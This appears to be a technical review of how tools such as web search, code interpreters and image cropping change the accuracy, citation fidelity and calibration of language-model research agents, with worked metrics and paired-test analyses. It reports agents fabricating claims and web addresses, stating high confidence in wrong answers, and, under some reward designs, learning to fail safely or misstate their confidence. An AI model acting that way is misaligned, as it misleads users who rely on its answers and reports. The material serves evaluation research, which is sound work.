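The correct response to the 25 unanswerable questions was to report that they had no answer. Gemini never did so, even though each system had two attempts at every question and needed only one success. Salesforce did so for 80% of them but answered none of the 25 answerable questions correctly. It still had the highest combined score, 40%, because reporting no answer was correct for half of the questions.

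*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests financial investment reports, found that 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. The rates in DeepHalluBench are similar, even though its tasks, unlike these, were chosen to provoke errors. But the two tests define and count claims differently, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Do early errors spread?

Zhan and colleagues found that few actions rested on an earlier unsupported claim, though they write of a "domino effect". The rate ranged from 0.2% for Perplexity to 1.8% for Qwen. The runs that people reviewed had about 155 actions each, so that is roughly one such action in every three runs for Perplexity and three per run for Qwen. A single one can matter if it sends the search in the wrong direction, as in the village example. But such actions are too rare for most fabricated claims to have come from a long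 chain of mistaken searches.

They also linked errors when an earlier false claim implied a later one or an action relied on it. Only the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce systems output enough of their intermediate steps for this. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce had fewer of these early errors and made over 40% of its errors in the last third.

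An error near the end has few later steps to influence, so errors that start chains would cluster early even if early errors were no more harmful than others. The 57% alone therefore doesn't show that early errors do more harm. A connection between two errors also doesn't prove that one caused the other. A model that has learned the wrong reason for the town's growth may write the same false claim twice, and it would have written the second without the first. Changing an early claim and rerunning the search, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals, would show whether that claim caused the later errors.

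For each question with a definite answer that a system got wrong, another language model looked for the earliest mistake that caused the wrong answer. For most systems, it usually picked a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. Some runs, though, contained no detectable error until the answer itself, so checking during the search would not have prevented the error. When Salesforce's agent had found nothing in such a run, it declined to answer, while the commercial systems often made something up.

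### Evidence that goes unread

The agents drew mostly on what they found early, which Zhan and colleagues call an anchor effect. The number of passages that supported a claim dropped sharply in later stages, even where the retrieved documents became more relevant. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent hardly changed this pattern on 20 queries, which suggests that the pattern depends more on how the agent works than on the model.

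Part of the drop may be harmless. The model doesn't need a late page that repeats a figure it already has. The relevance measure doesn't separate such a page from one with new information, because it only compares documents with the request.

The paper also reports that agents prefer evidence that appears many times. Among the most relevant quarter of groups of passages, they ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. But a group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so large groups are more likely to count. If each passage had an independent 16.4% chance of being used, a lone passage would go unused 83.6% of the time and a pair only 70%. The reported gap is smaller, so the counting method could explain all of it.

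Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, describe agents that face several plausible directions and follow one before collecting enough evidence to compare them. They had the agent write down several hypotheses, search for each separately within a limit, and compare the results before choosing. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on a set of hard search questions from 46.7 to 60.0. The method used fewer tool calls than five independent runs and beat the standard ways of running several searches in parallel, so extra searching alone doesn't explain the gain.

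*FALCA* (2026) describes a system that checks each candidate answer before relying on it. One part proposes candidates and another tries to refute them. The system deletes candidates that fail this check and turns open questions into new searches. In the village example, the refuting part would look for evidence against the claim about migration before the system searched for anything about schools.

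### Citations that don't support the claim

A misattributed claim is hard for a reader to spot because the claim and its citation both look right. *Deep FinResearch Bench* gives the example of a report that said the British competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024. The report cited the authority's own page on the case, but that page gives the date as 3 November.

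Sometimes a source supports only part of the sentence that cites it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation errors in systems that divide the work between several models. One report said that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release that supports only the first figure. The second looks like the model's own inference, but the citation at the end of the sentence appears to support both. In another case, the writing model paraphrased a note from the research model and dropped the note's citation, so the reader could no longer find the evidence.

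More searching doesn't seem to fix factual errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. With deeper search, accuracy fell while the other two measures stayed about the same. A reader who only checks whether a few links open will therefore miss most of the errors.

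### Addresses that never existed

A broken link in a citation doesn't show that a model made it up, because web pages often disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) use the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish dead links from fabricated ones. Their program requests each address and, if the request fails, looks for an archived copy. If there is one, the page once existed and the link is merely dead. If there isn't, the program counts the address as fabricated.

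The archive doesn't contain the whole web, so a real page that vanished before anyone saved it also counts as fabricated, which raises the rates. Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their rates lower bounds, partly because they leave out addresses whose servers block automated visits.

They applied the test to answers that other researchers had collected for 100 research queries. The table shows results for the two deep research agents, one of the underlying models with ordinary search, and the average of all eight models with ordinary search.

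| System | Addresses per query | Fabricated | Dead, but once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Eight models with search | 9.8 | 4.8% | 2.0% |

Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, more than twice the 4.8% rate of the models with ordinary search. The combined rate is high because of Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average model with search. Gemini's reports contained about 15 fabricated addresses on average, and OpenAI's contained between one and two.

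Long research doesn't have to produce fabricated web addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a fabrication rate of 4.8% with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep research agent, which suggests that the increase comes more from the agent's design than from the model. Rao and colleagues suspect that a model combining many pages may blend their addresses into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't test either idea without access to the systems. Two agents from 2025 are also weak evidence for a general rule about design.

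About 65% of the broken addresses from OpenAI's agent had once worked, as one would expect if its search engine had an outdated index. Four OpenAI models with ordinary search had no such dead links, so all their broken addresses counted as fabricated. This suggests that these models wrote some addresses without taking them from search results, though 18 to 35 broken addresses per model are too few to prove it.

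A system could prevent fabricated addresses entirely by accepting only those in its log of retrieved pages. Rao and colleagues tried a looser remedy, giving three models a tool that checks links. On 435 questions, the share of broken addresses in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, though most of those sampled were live pages that block automated visits.

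A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, in one case over 14 rounds. Checking that a link works is also only a minimum test, which the page about the Amazon investigation would pass.

### Failed calls left in the context

When a model writes faulty code, the interpreter returns an error message, and both the code and the message stay in the context while the model tries again. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRUNETIR*, counted failed calls when Qwen3-8B worked on competition problems with Python. Runs with a wrong answer contained 14.6 failed calls on average, compared with 2.0 in runs with a right answer. The medians were 4 and 1, so a few runs with very many failures account for much of the difference.

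Hard problems make both failed calls and wrong answers more likely, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that failed calls cause wrong answers. The evidence for a causal effect comes from removing the failed calls and seeing how the answers change.

PruneTIR, the researchers' method, does this in three ways. When the model makes a successful call after one or more failures, the software deletes the failed attempts and keeps only the successful one. If two further attempts also fail, it deletes everything from the first failure onward and lets the model try again from there. After two such restarts in a row, it tells the model to calculate without the interpreter for now. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy, averaged over 32 runs, as these steps are added one at a time.

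| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed calls left in | 62.1% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| Failed calls deleted after a success | 64.5% | 52.9% | 31.9% |
| Also restarting when stuck | 69.6% | 58.8% | 35.5% |
| Also calculating by hand after repeated restarts | 72.7% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

Only the second row isolates the effect of old failures in the context. Deleting them raised all three scores by 0.9 to 2.4 points, though any one of those gains could be chance. So leaving failed calls in the context probably does some harm, but not much. Most of the improvement came from the restarts, which give the model a new attempt as well as a cleaner context.

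The restarts seem to work by getting the model out of loops. Without PruneTIR, at least 5% of runs reached the limit of 50 tool calls, and some ended without an answer. With it, 95% of runs needed no more than about ten. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a model that can't see its old mistakes repeats them. On AIME 2024, syntax errors that the model had already fixed came back 0.13 times on average with PruneTIR and 0.60 times without it.

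Starting again makes the model write about 38% more text per problem. A simpler alternative is to solve each problem three times and take the most common answer. That scored 73.3%, 56.7% and 35.0% on the three sets, which is about as good as PruneTIR on two of them and worse on AIME 2025, and it used roughly twice as much text as PruneTIR.

Nearly all of these experiments tested mathematics with a code interpreter. The gain on science questions was smaller, from 47.1% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the method with a search engine, where it would need another way to recognise a failure. They suggest treating clearly irrelevant results as failed calls. But the pages about the village schools were relevant to the query that found them, so the software would keep them, along with the unsupported note that prompted the search.

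## How tools change a model's confidence

A reader who can't check an answer has to rely partly on how sure the model sounds. In the town example, a reader might use the figure if the model says "I'm 95% sure it grew by 7.5%," but look it up if the model says "I'm 40% sure." These percentages help only if the model is right about 95% of the time when it claims 95%, and likewise for 40%. This match between stated confidence and the share of right answers is called calibration.

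A model's accuracy does not determine how well calibrated it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. So a tool could make a model's answers more accurate while making its confidence a less reliable sign of whether they are correct.

Researchers usually measure confidence by asking the model to write a number next to its answer. Xu and colleagues instead used token probabilities to decide whether to trust a program.

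### Three ways to score confidence

Suppose a model answers three questions. Its stated confidence is 90% for a right answer, 90% for a wrong one and 30% for another wrong one.

Calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, use five equal ranges of confidence. With $N$ answers in total and $n_i$ in range $i$, the expected calibration error is

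$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(i) - \text{conf}(i)\bigr|$$

In the example, the two answers at 90% fall in the same range. Half of them are right, so the gap is 0.4. The answer at 30% has a gap of 0.3. The weighted average is $(2 \times 0.4 + 0.3)/3$, or about 0.37.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

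$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score here is $(0.1^2 + 0.9^2 + 0.3^2)/3$, or about 0.30. Lower is better for both measures, but the Brier score also depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always gives 50% confidence and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.25.

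Mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP) is the average stated confidence over the wrong answers only. In the example, it is $(0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6$. MCIP doesn't measure calibration by itself, because a model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an MCIP of 0.9.

### Search and code in one small model

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tool's effect on confidence depends on the type of tool. They class web search and document retrieval as evidence tools, and code interpreters, calculators and symbolic solvers as verification tools.

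The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, in three setups: answering from memory, using a tool because its prompt said to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning. The search model was trained like Search-R1, and the code model was trained with a similar method for Python. The factual questions came from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Each cell in the table gives the results from memory, with prompted tool use, and with trained tool use, in that order.

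| Questions | Tool | Accuracy | MCIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5 → 34.3 → 43.1% | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7 → 22.4 → 27.4% | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2 → 4.4 → 18.2% | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7 → 5.8 → 19.8% | 0.968 → 0.904 → 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4 → 48.6 → 77.0% | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

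Confidence in wrong answers was higher when a model used search after training than when it answered from memory, and lower when it used code. Both differences were statistically significant.

Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. An interpreter returns an error message when code fails, which alerts the model to a problem. A search engine almost always returns something, and the model may treat the search itself as a sufficient check. The passages it returns also tend to share words with the query, which can make them look like evidence even when they don't answer it.

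The explanation is plausible, but an interpreter reports only some kinds of error. In Cheng and colleagues' counting problem, the code relied on a false assumption but ran without raising an error, and it hid the only sign of the mistake.

### Accuracy rose more than confidence

Search probably improved the model's calibration overall, even though it made the model more confident when it was wrong. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 27.6 points and confidence in wrong answers by only 6.9. The trained search version had a calibration error of 0.528. Xuan and colleagues don't report the error for the version without search, but it can't be smaller than the gap between that version's average confidence and its accuracy. If its average confidence was close to its MCIP of 0.879, the gap was about 0.72. For the version without search to match the search version's calibration error, its average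 confidence would have had to be 0.68 or lower.

The MCIP figures also cover only questions that all three versions got wrong. Using the same questions makes the comparison fairer, since a more accurate version would otherwise be scored on a harder set of failures. But this restriction leaves out questions that the model got right from memory but wrong after searching, where false confidence does the most harm.

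For code, the prompted version is weak evidence of a benefit. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by almost two thirds, and it may have been less confident simply because its programs kept failing. The trained version is stronger evidence, because it was more accurate and also less confident when wrong. Its calibration error was still 0.692 on AIME 2024, higher than the search version's 0.528 on Natural Questions. On the easier problems of MATH-500, the error was only 0.151, so calibration depended heavily on the difficulty of the questions.

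The model also used the tools on different kinds of questions, search for factual ones and code for mathematics, and its confidence on mathematics started so high that it could hardly rise. A cleaner test would offer each tool on the same questions, such as the one about the town's growth, which requires search for the census figures and allows code for the division.

### Larger search agents don't agree

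Zhou and colleagues report that search raises calibration error. On their 289 questions about hard-to-find facts on the Chinese web, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% without search to 65% with it. They say that BrowseComp, an earlier set of hard search questions in English, showed the same trend.

With search, the model's accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6%. If nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus calibration error, so it fell from about 82% to 73%, a smaller drop than the one in accuracy.

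The other results don't support a general rule either. The nine search products had an average calibration error of 49%, compared with 67% for the 15 models without search. OpenAI's Deep Research had the lowest error, 9%, and the highest accuracy, 42.9%. The two groups contain different models, so this doesn't show that search improves calibration. The grading instructions also assigned 100% confidence to any response that didn't state one, which would inflate the error of any system that omitted its confidence.

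A better design is to test the same models on the same questions with search on and off. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) did this with four commercial models and reported that all four were worse calibrated with search. GPT-5's calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17, while its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%.

Kale's explanation is overconfidence, but the numbers don't fit it. A model that gets 9.3% of questions wrong can be overconfident by at most 0.093 on average, even if it claims certainty every time. Another table implies that GPT-5 missed 418 questions without search, but an accuracy of 75.5% on 783 questions means only about 192 misses. The results are inconclusive until these conflicts are resolved.

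Two other tests show how much search agents differ. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 of the BrowseComp questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Their figures are for the better of two search engines. In *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 300 questions about Korea, with at most ten searches each.

| Search agent | Tested by | Accuracy | Calibration error |
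|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Chen and colleagues | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 | Chen and colleagues | 63.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Chen and colleagues | 36.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Chen and colleagues | 35.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chen and colleagues | 28.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Lee and colleagues | 45.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Lee and colleagues | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lee and colleagues | 30.0% | 17.7% |

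Neither test includes the same agents without search, so the effect of search can't be isolated. Still, the results show that search agents don't have to be severely overconfident. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally accurate with the same search engine, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was more than four times as large.

Reasoning may explain some of these differences. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models adjust their confidence more accurately when they explore alternatives and go back over earlier steps. o3 and GPT-5 do this at length, while GPT-4.1 doesn't. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, was badly calibrated. In Chen and colleagues' tests, raising the reasoning effort lowered the calibration error of gpt-oss-20b from 36.3% to 27.8% but hardly changed that of gpt-oss-120b.

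The quality of the evidence also affects calibration. When Chen and colleagues replaced a simple keyword search with the better engine, calibration error fell for eight of the ten models for which they report it. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), translating the documents into other languages lowered agents' accuracy by roughly 16 to 23 points and raised their calibration error. Agents don't seem to lower their confidence enough when good evidence is harder to find.

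Forecasting provides some evidence in favour of search. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models estimate the probability of events traded on a prediction market, with and without search. Search improved every model's overall Brier score relative to the market's, although it made forecasts worse in 6 of 50 combinations of model and market stage. The Brier score also improves when forecasts become more accurate, so this result doesn't show that calibration improved, but it does suggest that search makes the stated probabilities more useful on average.

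The larger systems therefore give no consistent answer about whether search harms calibration, and these tests don't cover code execution at all.

### Overconfident numbers can still rank answers

A miscalibrated confidence score can still help a user choose which answers to check. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two open models on BrowseComp. When the models reported 90% to 94% confidence, at most 53% of their answers were right. But almost none were right below 70% confidence, and above 95% the models' accuracy was more than double their overall average.

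Ou and colleagues used a model's confidence to decide when it should try again. Their software restarted the search until the model's confidence reached a threshold or the model had made ten attempts. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. Taking the most common of ten answers gave an accuracy of 47.5%.

The prompt instructed the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to say they couldn't find it. These instructions may have produced many of the low-confidence guesses, so the ranking might work less well for a model that can decline to answer.

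### A reward that includes confidence

A reward for the final answer alone gives a right answer the same score at any confidence, and a wrong answer too. Xuan and colleagues added the stated confidence to the reward. Let $q$ be the confidence, and let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest version subtracts a Brier penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$R = c - \lambda (q - c)^2$$

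With $\lambda = 1$, an answer given with zero confidence receives a reward of 0 whether it is right ($1 - 1 = 0$) or wrong.

This matters most for a model that starts out overconfident. A model that is right 30% of the time but always reports 90% confidence scores about −0.27 per question on average. It could raise that to 0 by giving a useless answer with zero confidence. Reporting its true chance of 30% would score slightly higher, at 0.09, but the model may learn to give the useless answer first. Trying to answer hard questions also gains little, since a model with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average even if it reports that chance exactly.

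Xuan and colleagues' margin-separated calibration reward keeps the scores for right and wrong answers apart:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. With both weights at 1, the overconfident model above averages 0.03, so giving up is no longer the better option.

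If both weights equal $\beta$, the formula is just the simple version with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by $1 + \beta$. This difference in scale has little effect because training divides each reward by the spread within its group. In this case, the smaller weight on confidence prevents the safe failure. If the weights differ, the model gets the most reward by misstating its confidence. For example, if $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the most reward by claiming 67%.

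The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions not used in training. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Brier penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
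| Brier penalty, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The margin-separated reward cut calibration error by 68% without lowering accuracy. This was the largest reduction Xuan and colleagues report for it; on the same questions, it cut the error by 66% and 63% for two other small models. The full Brier penalty produced almost perfect calibration but lost over a third of the right answers, as expected if the model had learned to fail safely. The penalty with $\lambda = 1/3$ did nearly as well as the margin-separated reward, which is consistent with their closely related formulas.

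Lowering all the confidence figures would also reduce calibration error, but it wouldn't change the ranking of the answers. The rise in the ranking score from 0.702 to 0.763 suggests that the model learned something about which answers were likely to be wrong. Xuan and colleagues compared their method with a fixed rescaling of confidence, which lowered the error only to 0.583. A rescaling fitted to other questions would have been a harder test.

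Better search can have a similar effect. The results in the table come from searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With live web search, the model trained only on right answers answered 76.2% of the same questions correctly. Even with 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been only 0.24.

The reward also helped with code, lowering calibration error from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024 and from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. All of these models had 7 billion parameters or fewer and gave short answers with a single confidence figure. A research report would need a figure for each claim, so that a reader could tell the well-supported census numbers from a guess about why people left the villages.

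## Measuring the net effect

A tool can correct some of a model's wrong answers, make some of its right answers wrong, and lead it to answer wrongly where it would otherwise have said "I don't know." Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so it can rise even when the model gives more wrong answers.

Suppose a developer asks a model the same 1,000 questions without a search tool and then with one.

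| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 600 | 250 | 150 |
| With the tool | 720 | 40 | 240 |

In an invented example, a model without a tool answers 750 of 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. With the tool, it answers 960 and gets 720 right. Accuracy rises by 12 points, but false answers rise by 9 points, and the share of its answers that are right falls from 80% to 75%. The browsing model in *WebGPT* showed a similar loss of caution.

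### Gains and harms

The totals don't show which answers changed. To find out, the developer has to pair the two results for each question. Here is one set of pairs that fits the totals:

| Without the tool | Right with it | Abstained with it | Wrong with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 550 | 5 | 45 | 600 |
| Abstained | 130 | 30 | 90 | 250 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 | 105 | 150 |
| Total | 720 | 40 | 240 | 1,000 |

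A gain is a question that becomes right when the developer switches the tool on, and a harm is one that stops being right. There are 170 gains (130 + 40) and 50 harms (5 + 45). With $G$ gains and $H$ harms among $N$ questions,

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = \frac{G}{N} - \frac{H}{N} = 0.17 - 0.05 = 0.12$$

The same 12-point improvement could come from 120 gains and no harms, or from 400 gains and 280 harms. These two outcomes would be very different for someone who already relied on the model's answers, so the developer should report both counts.

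Even these two counts leave out the 90 questions on which the model used to abstain and now answers wrongly. These questions account for two thirds of the new false answers, but they count as neither gains nor harms because the model never answered them correctly.

To test whether the tool really helps, the developer needs only the 220 questions that changed. If the tool made no difference, each of them would be as likely to be a gain as a harm, like a coin toss. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, measures how far the counts are from an even split:

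$$z = \frac{G - H}{\sqrt{G + H}} = \frac{120}{\sqrt{220}} \approx 8.1$$

Chance alone gives a value above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time, so it can't plausibly explain a value of 8.1. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in accuracy is 12 ± 2.8 points, but it would be 12 ± 4.1 points if the developer had used two separate sets of 1,000 questions.

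### The cost of a false answer

Whether this tool is an improvement depends on how bad a false answer is. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a false answer $-\lambda$. The model then scores $600 - 150\lambda$ without the tool and $720 - 240\lambda$ with it. The tool comes out ahead only if

$$120 > 90\lambda, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda < \tfrac{4}{3}$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, the model scores 480 with the tool and 450 without it. If a wrong answer loses twice that many, the scores fall to 240 with the tool and 300 without it, so the model does better without the tool.

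With the tool, the model answers 210 more questions, and overall it has 120 more right answers and 90 more wrong ones, so the extra answers are in effect 57% right. Someone playing a quiz without penalties would want them, unlike a pharmacist checking a dose. Since users differ, the developer can report the break-even penalty and let them decide. Here, the tool breaks even when a wrong answer does $120/90 = 4/3$ as much harm as a right answer does good.

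The developer might also get the model to abstain more. If it withheld its 210 least confident answers, it would answer 750 questions, the same number as without the tool. If more than 90 of the withheld answers were wrong, it would give more right answers and fewer wrong ones than it did without the tool. This only works if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough.

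### Six arms of an experiment

Comparing results with the tool on and off measures the total effect but doesn't identify its causes. To find the causes, the developer needs more versions of the experiment, called arms.

| Arm | In the town example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Tool off | The model answers from memory | What the model can do alone |
| Tool on | The search returns the census page | The total effect, compared with tool off |
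| Placebo tool | Every search returns "no information" | The effect of the tool's description and the calling loop |
| Corrupted tool | The page gives 561,000 instead of 516,000 | How readily the model believes false returns |
| Missing tool | The user asks for a search, but there is no search tool | Invented calls and invented results |
| Unnecessary tool | The question already gives both census figures | Whether the tool spoils answers that don't need it |

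The first four arms should use the same questions, instructions and settings. Subtracting the placebo result from the tool-on result then gives the effect of the information, and the corrupted arm gives the adoption and override rates.

The missing-tool arm needs matching requests for which the tool is present, which the test by Yin and colleagues lacked.

A test of unnecessary tool use needs a control run without the tool to confirm that the model knew the answers. Paturi and colleagues included this control and scored the answers as well as the calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely called the unnecessary tool but got most of the easy questions wrong, so it would have looked good if they had scored only the calls.

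Questions of graded difficulty would improve this arm further. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses three levels of difficulty in each of its test environments. Its method predicts from the model's activations whether a question needs a tool, which cut calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Many of the avoided calls therefore added little accuracy. Prompting the models to make fewer calls worked less well, and accuracy fell most per avoided call on hard tasks.

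### What happens when the tool returns nothing

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six open models with tools, without tools, and with placebo tools that returned "no information" for every call. The questions covered molecules, graphs (networks of linked points), musical scores, financial tables and mathematics. The table gives the six models' average accuracy, calculated from each model's published results.

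| Questions | Reasoning, no tools | Placebo tools | Working tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 53.2% | 44.0% | 92.2% |
| Graphs | 88.0% | 74.8% | 93.5% |
| Music | 42.8% | 41.7% | 54.8% |
| Tables | 70.3% | 44.7% | 53.0% |
| Mathematics | 77.3% | 64.8% | 67.7% |

For molecules and graphs, one call returns the answer, and the models did much better with working tools. For tables and mathematics, the tools return values that the model still has to combine, and the average model did worse with working tools than with reasoning alone. The placebo arm shows that the returned values helped a little, so they did not cause this loss. In tables, the loop with empty returns lowered scores by about 26 points, and adding the information raised them by about 8.

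The effect of tools varies widely between the models in these averages. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B did as well with tools as without, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56% to 30% with tools. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) also found that tools helped most on short factual questions, while the gains on mathematics were weak or negative. An average over several kinds of questions therefore depends heavily on the proportion of each kind.

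Even within one kind of question, average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some questions falls. Tools raised every model's overall accuracy in music by 10 to 15 points. But on questions about the key of a piece, the tool was right only 63% of the time, and the models' accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points.

The placebo isn't perfectly neutral, because "no information" can itself change what a model does. Four models kept calling the empty tools until they ran out of calls, in 17% to 68% of their runs on tables. A model with a working tool should do this less often, so the placebo probably overstates the harm from the loop. The format of the calls also affected how many of Llama's table runs ended at a limit, with the share falling from 61% to 8% when it used its built-in format for tool calls instead of plain text.

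### Splitting up the loss

With one more arm, Zhang and colleagues separated the cost of writing in the format of tool calls from the cost of the empty loop. The total effect is then a sum of three differences:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{tool}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{reasoning}} = \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{loop}} + \Delta_{\text{returns}}$$

For GPT-4.1-mini on school mathematics, the sum is $-4.0 - 37.9 + 27.8 = -14.1$ points. On HotpotQA, it is only $-1.4 - 0.8 + 1.6 = -0.6$ points. The HotpotQA prompts already contained the passages, so the model could presumably answer from them even when its tools returned nothing.

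The returns term can overstate a tool's usefulness. If a model solves a problem by reasoning alone, fails with the empty calculator and succeeds with the working one, the term counts the problem as a gain from the tool, even though the tool only corrected a failure that the loop caused. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure how many of the problems counted as gains the model can solve without any tool.

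The breakdown of failures also lets us calculate the gains and harms. With the calculator, GPT-4.1-mini failed on 585 of 2,500 problems, but it had solved 69.7% of those 585 by ordinary reasoning. That makes about 408 harms, compared with 55 gains.

More accurate calculator results would not have prevented the drop in accuracy. In another arm of the experiment, the calculator returned the correct final answer to every call, but GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, compared with 90.7% with ordinary reasoning. When it answered incorrectly, it must have either made no successful call or failed to use the answer it received.

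### Black images instead of evidence

*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo for an image-cropping tool. Its 300 questions are about tiny details in crowded images, such as a title on a full bookshelf. The real tool returns the chosen part of the image at high resolution, while the placebo returns a black image of the same size.

The last column of the table gives the share of runs in which at least one crop contained the whole detail.

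| Model | No tool | Black crops | Real crops | Gains | Harms | Detail in a crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 12.0% | 56.0% | 129 | 15 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1% | 13.3% | 48.0% | 111 | 11 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% | 75 | 20 | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.6% | 7.0% | 28.4% | 63 | 16 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 26 | 17 | 20.3% |

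All of these models did slightly worse with black crops than with no tool, so the improvement came from what the real crops showed. But on V\* Bench, an older test of visual search, the nine models that Chen and colleagues tested scored between 76% and 87% even when every crop was black. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its tool well.

Qwen's 26 gains and 17 harms are weak evidence that the tool helped it. The paired test gives $z = 9/\sqrt{43} \approx 1.4$, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. But Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison three times and got a rise of about 3.1 points each time, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

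These results are compatible because repeating the runs measures how stable the rise is on these 300 questions, while the paired test assesses whether it would hold for similar questions. The close agreement between runs may also have been luck. Accuracy varied by 0.7 to 0.8 points between runs in each arm, so the difference between arms should normally vary by about 1.1 points.

The harms may also be partly luck. Qwen answered only about 25 questions correctly without the tool, so 17 harms would mean that the tool made it miss two thirds of those. But it also got 17 questions right when given only the text. Some of its correct answers were presumably guesses, and it would often have gotten those questions wrong in a second run even without a tool.

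### How chance produces gains and harms

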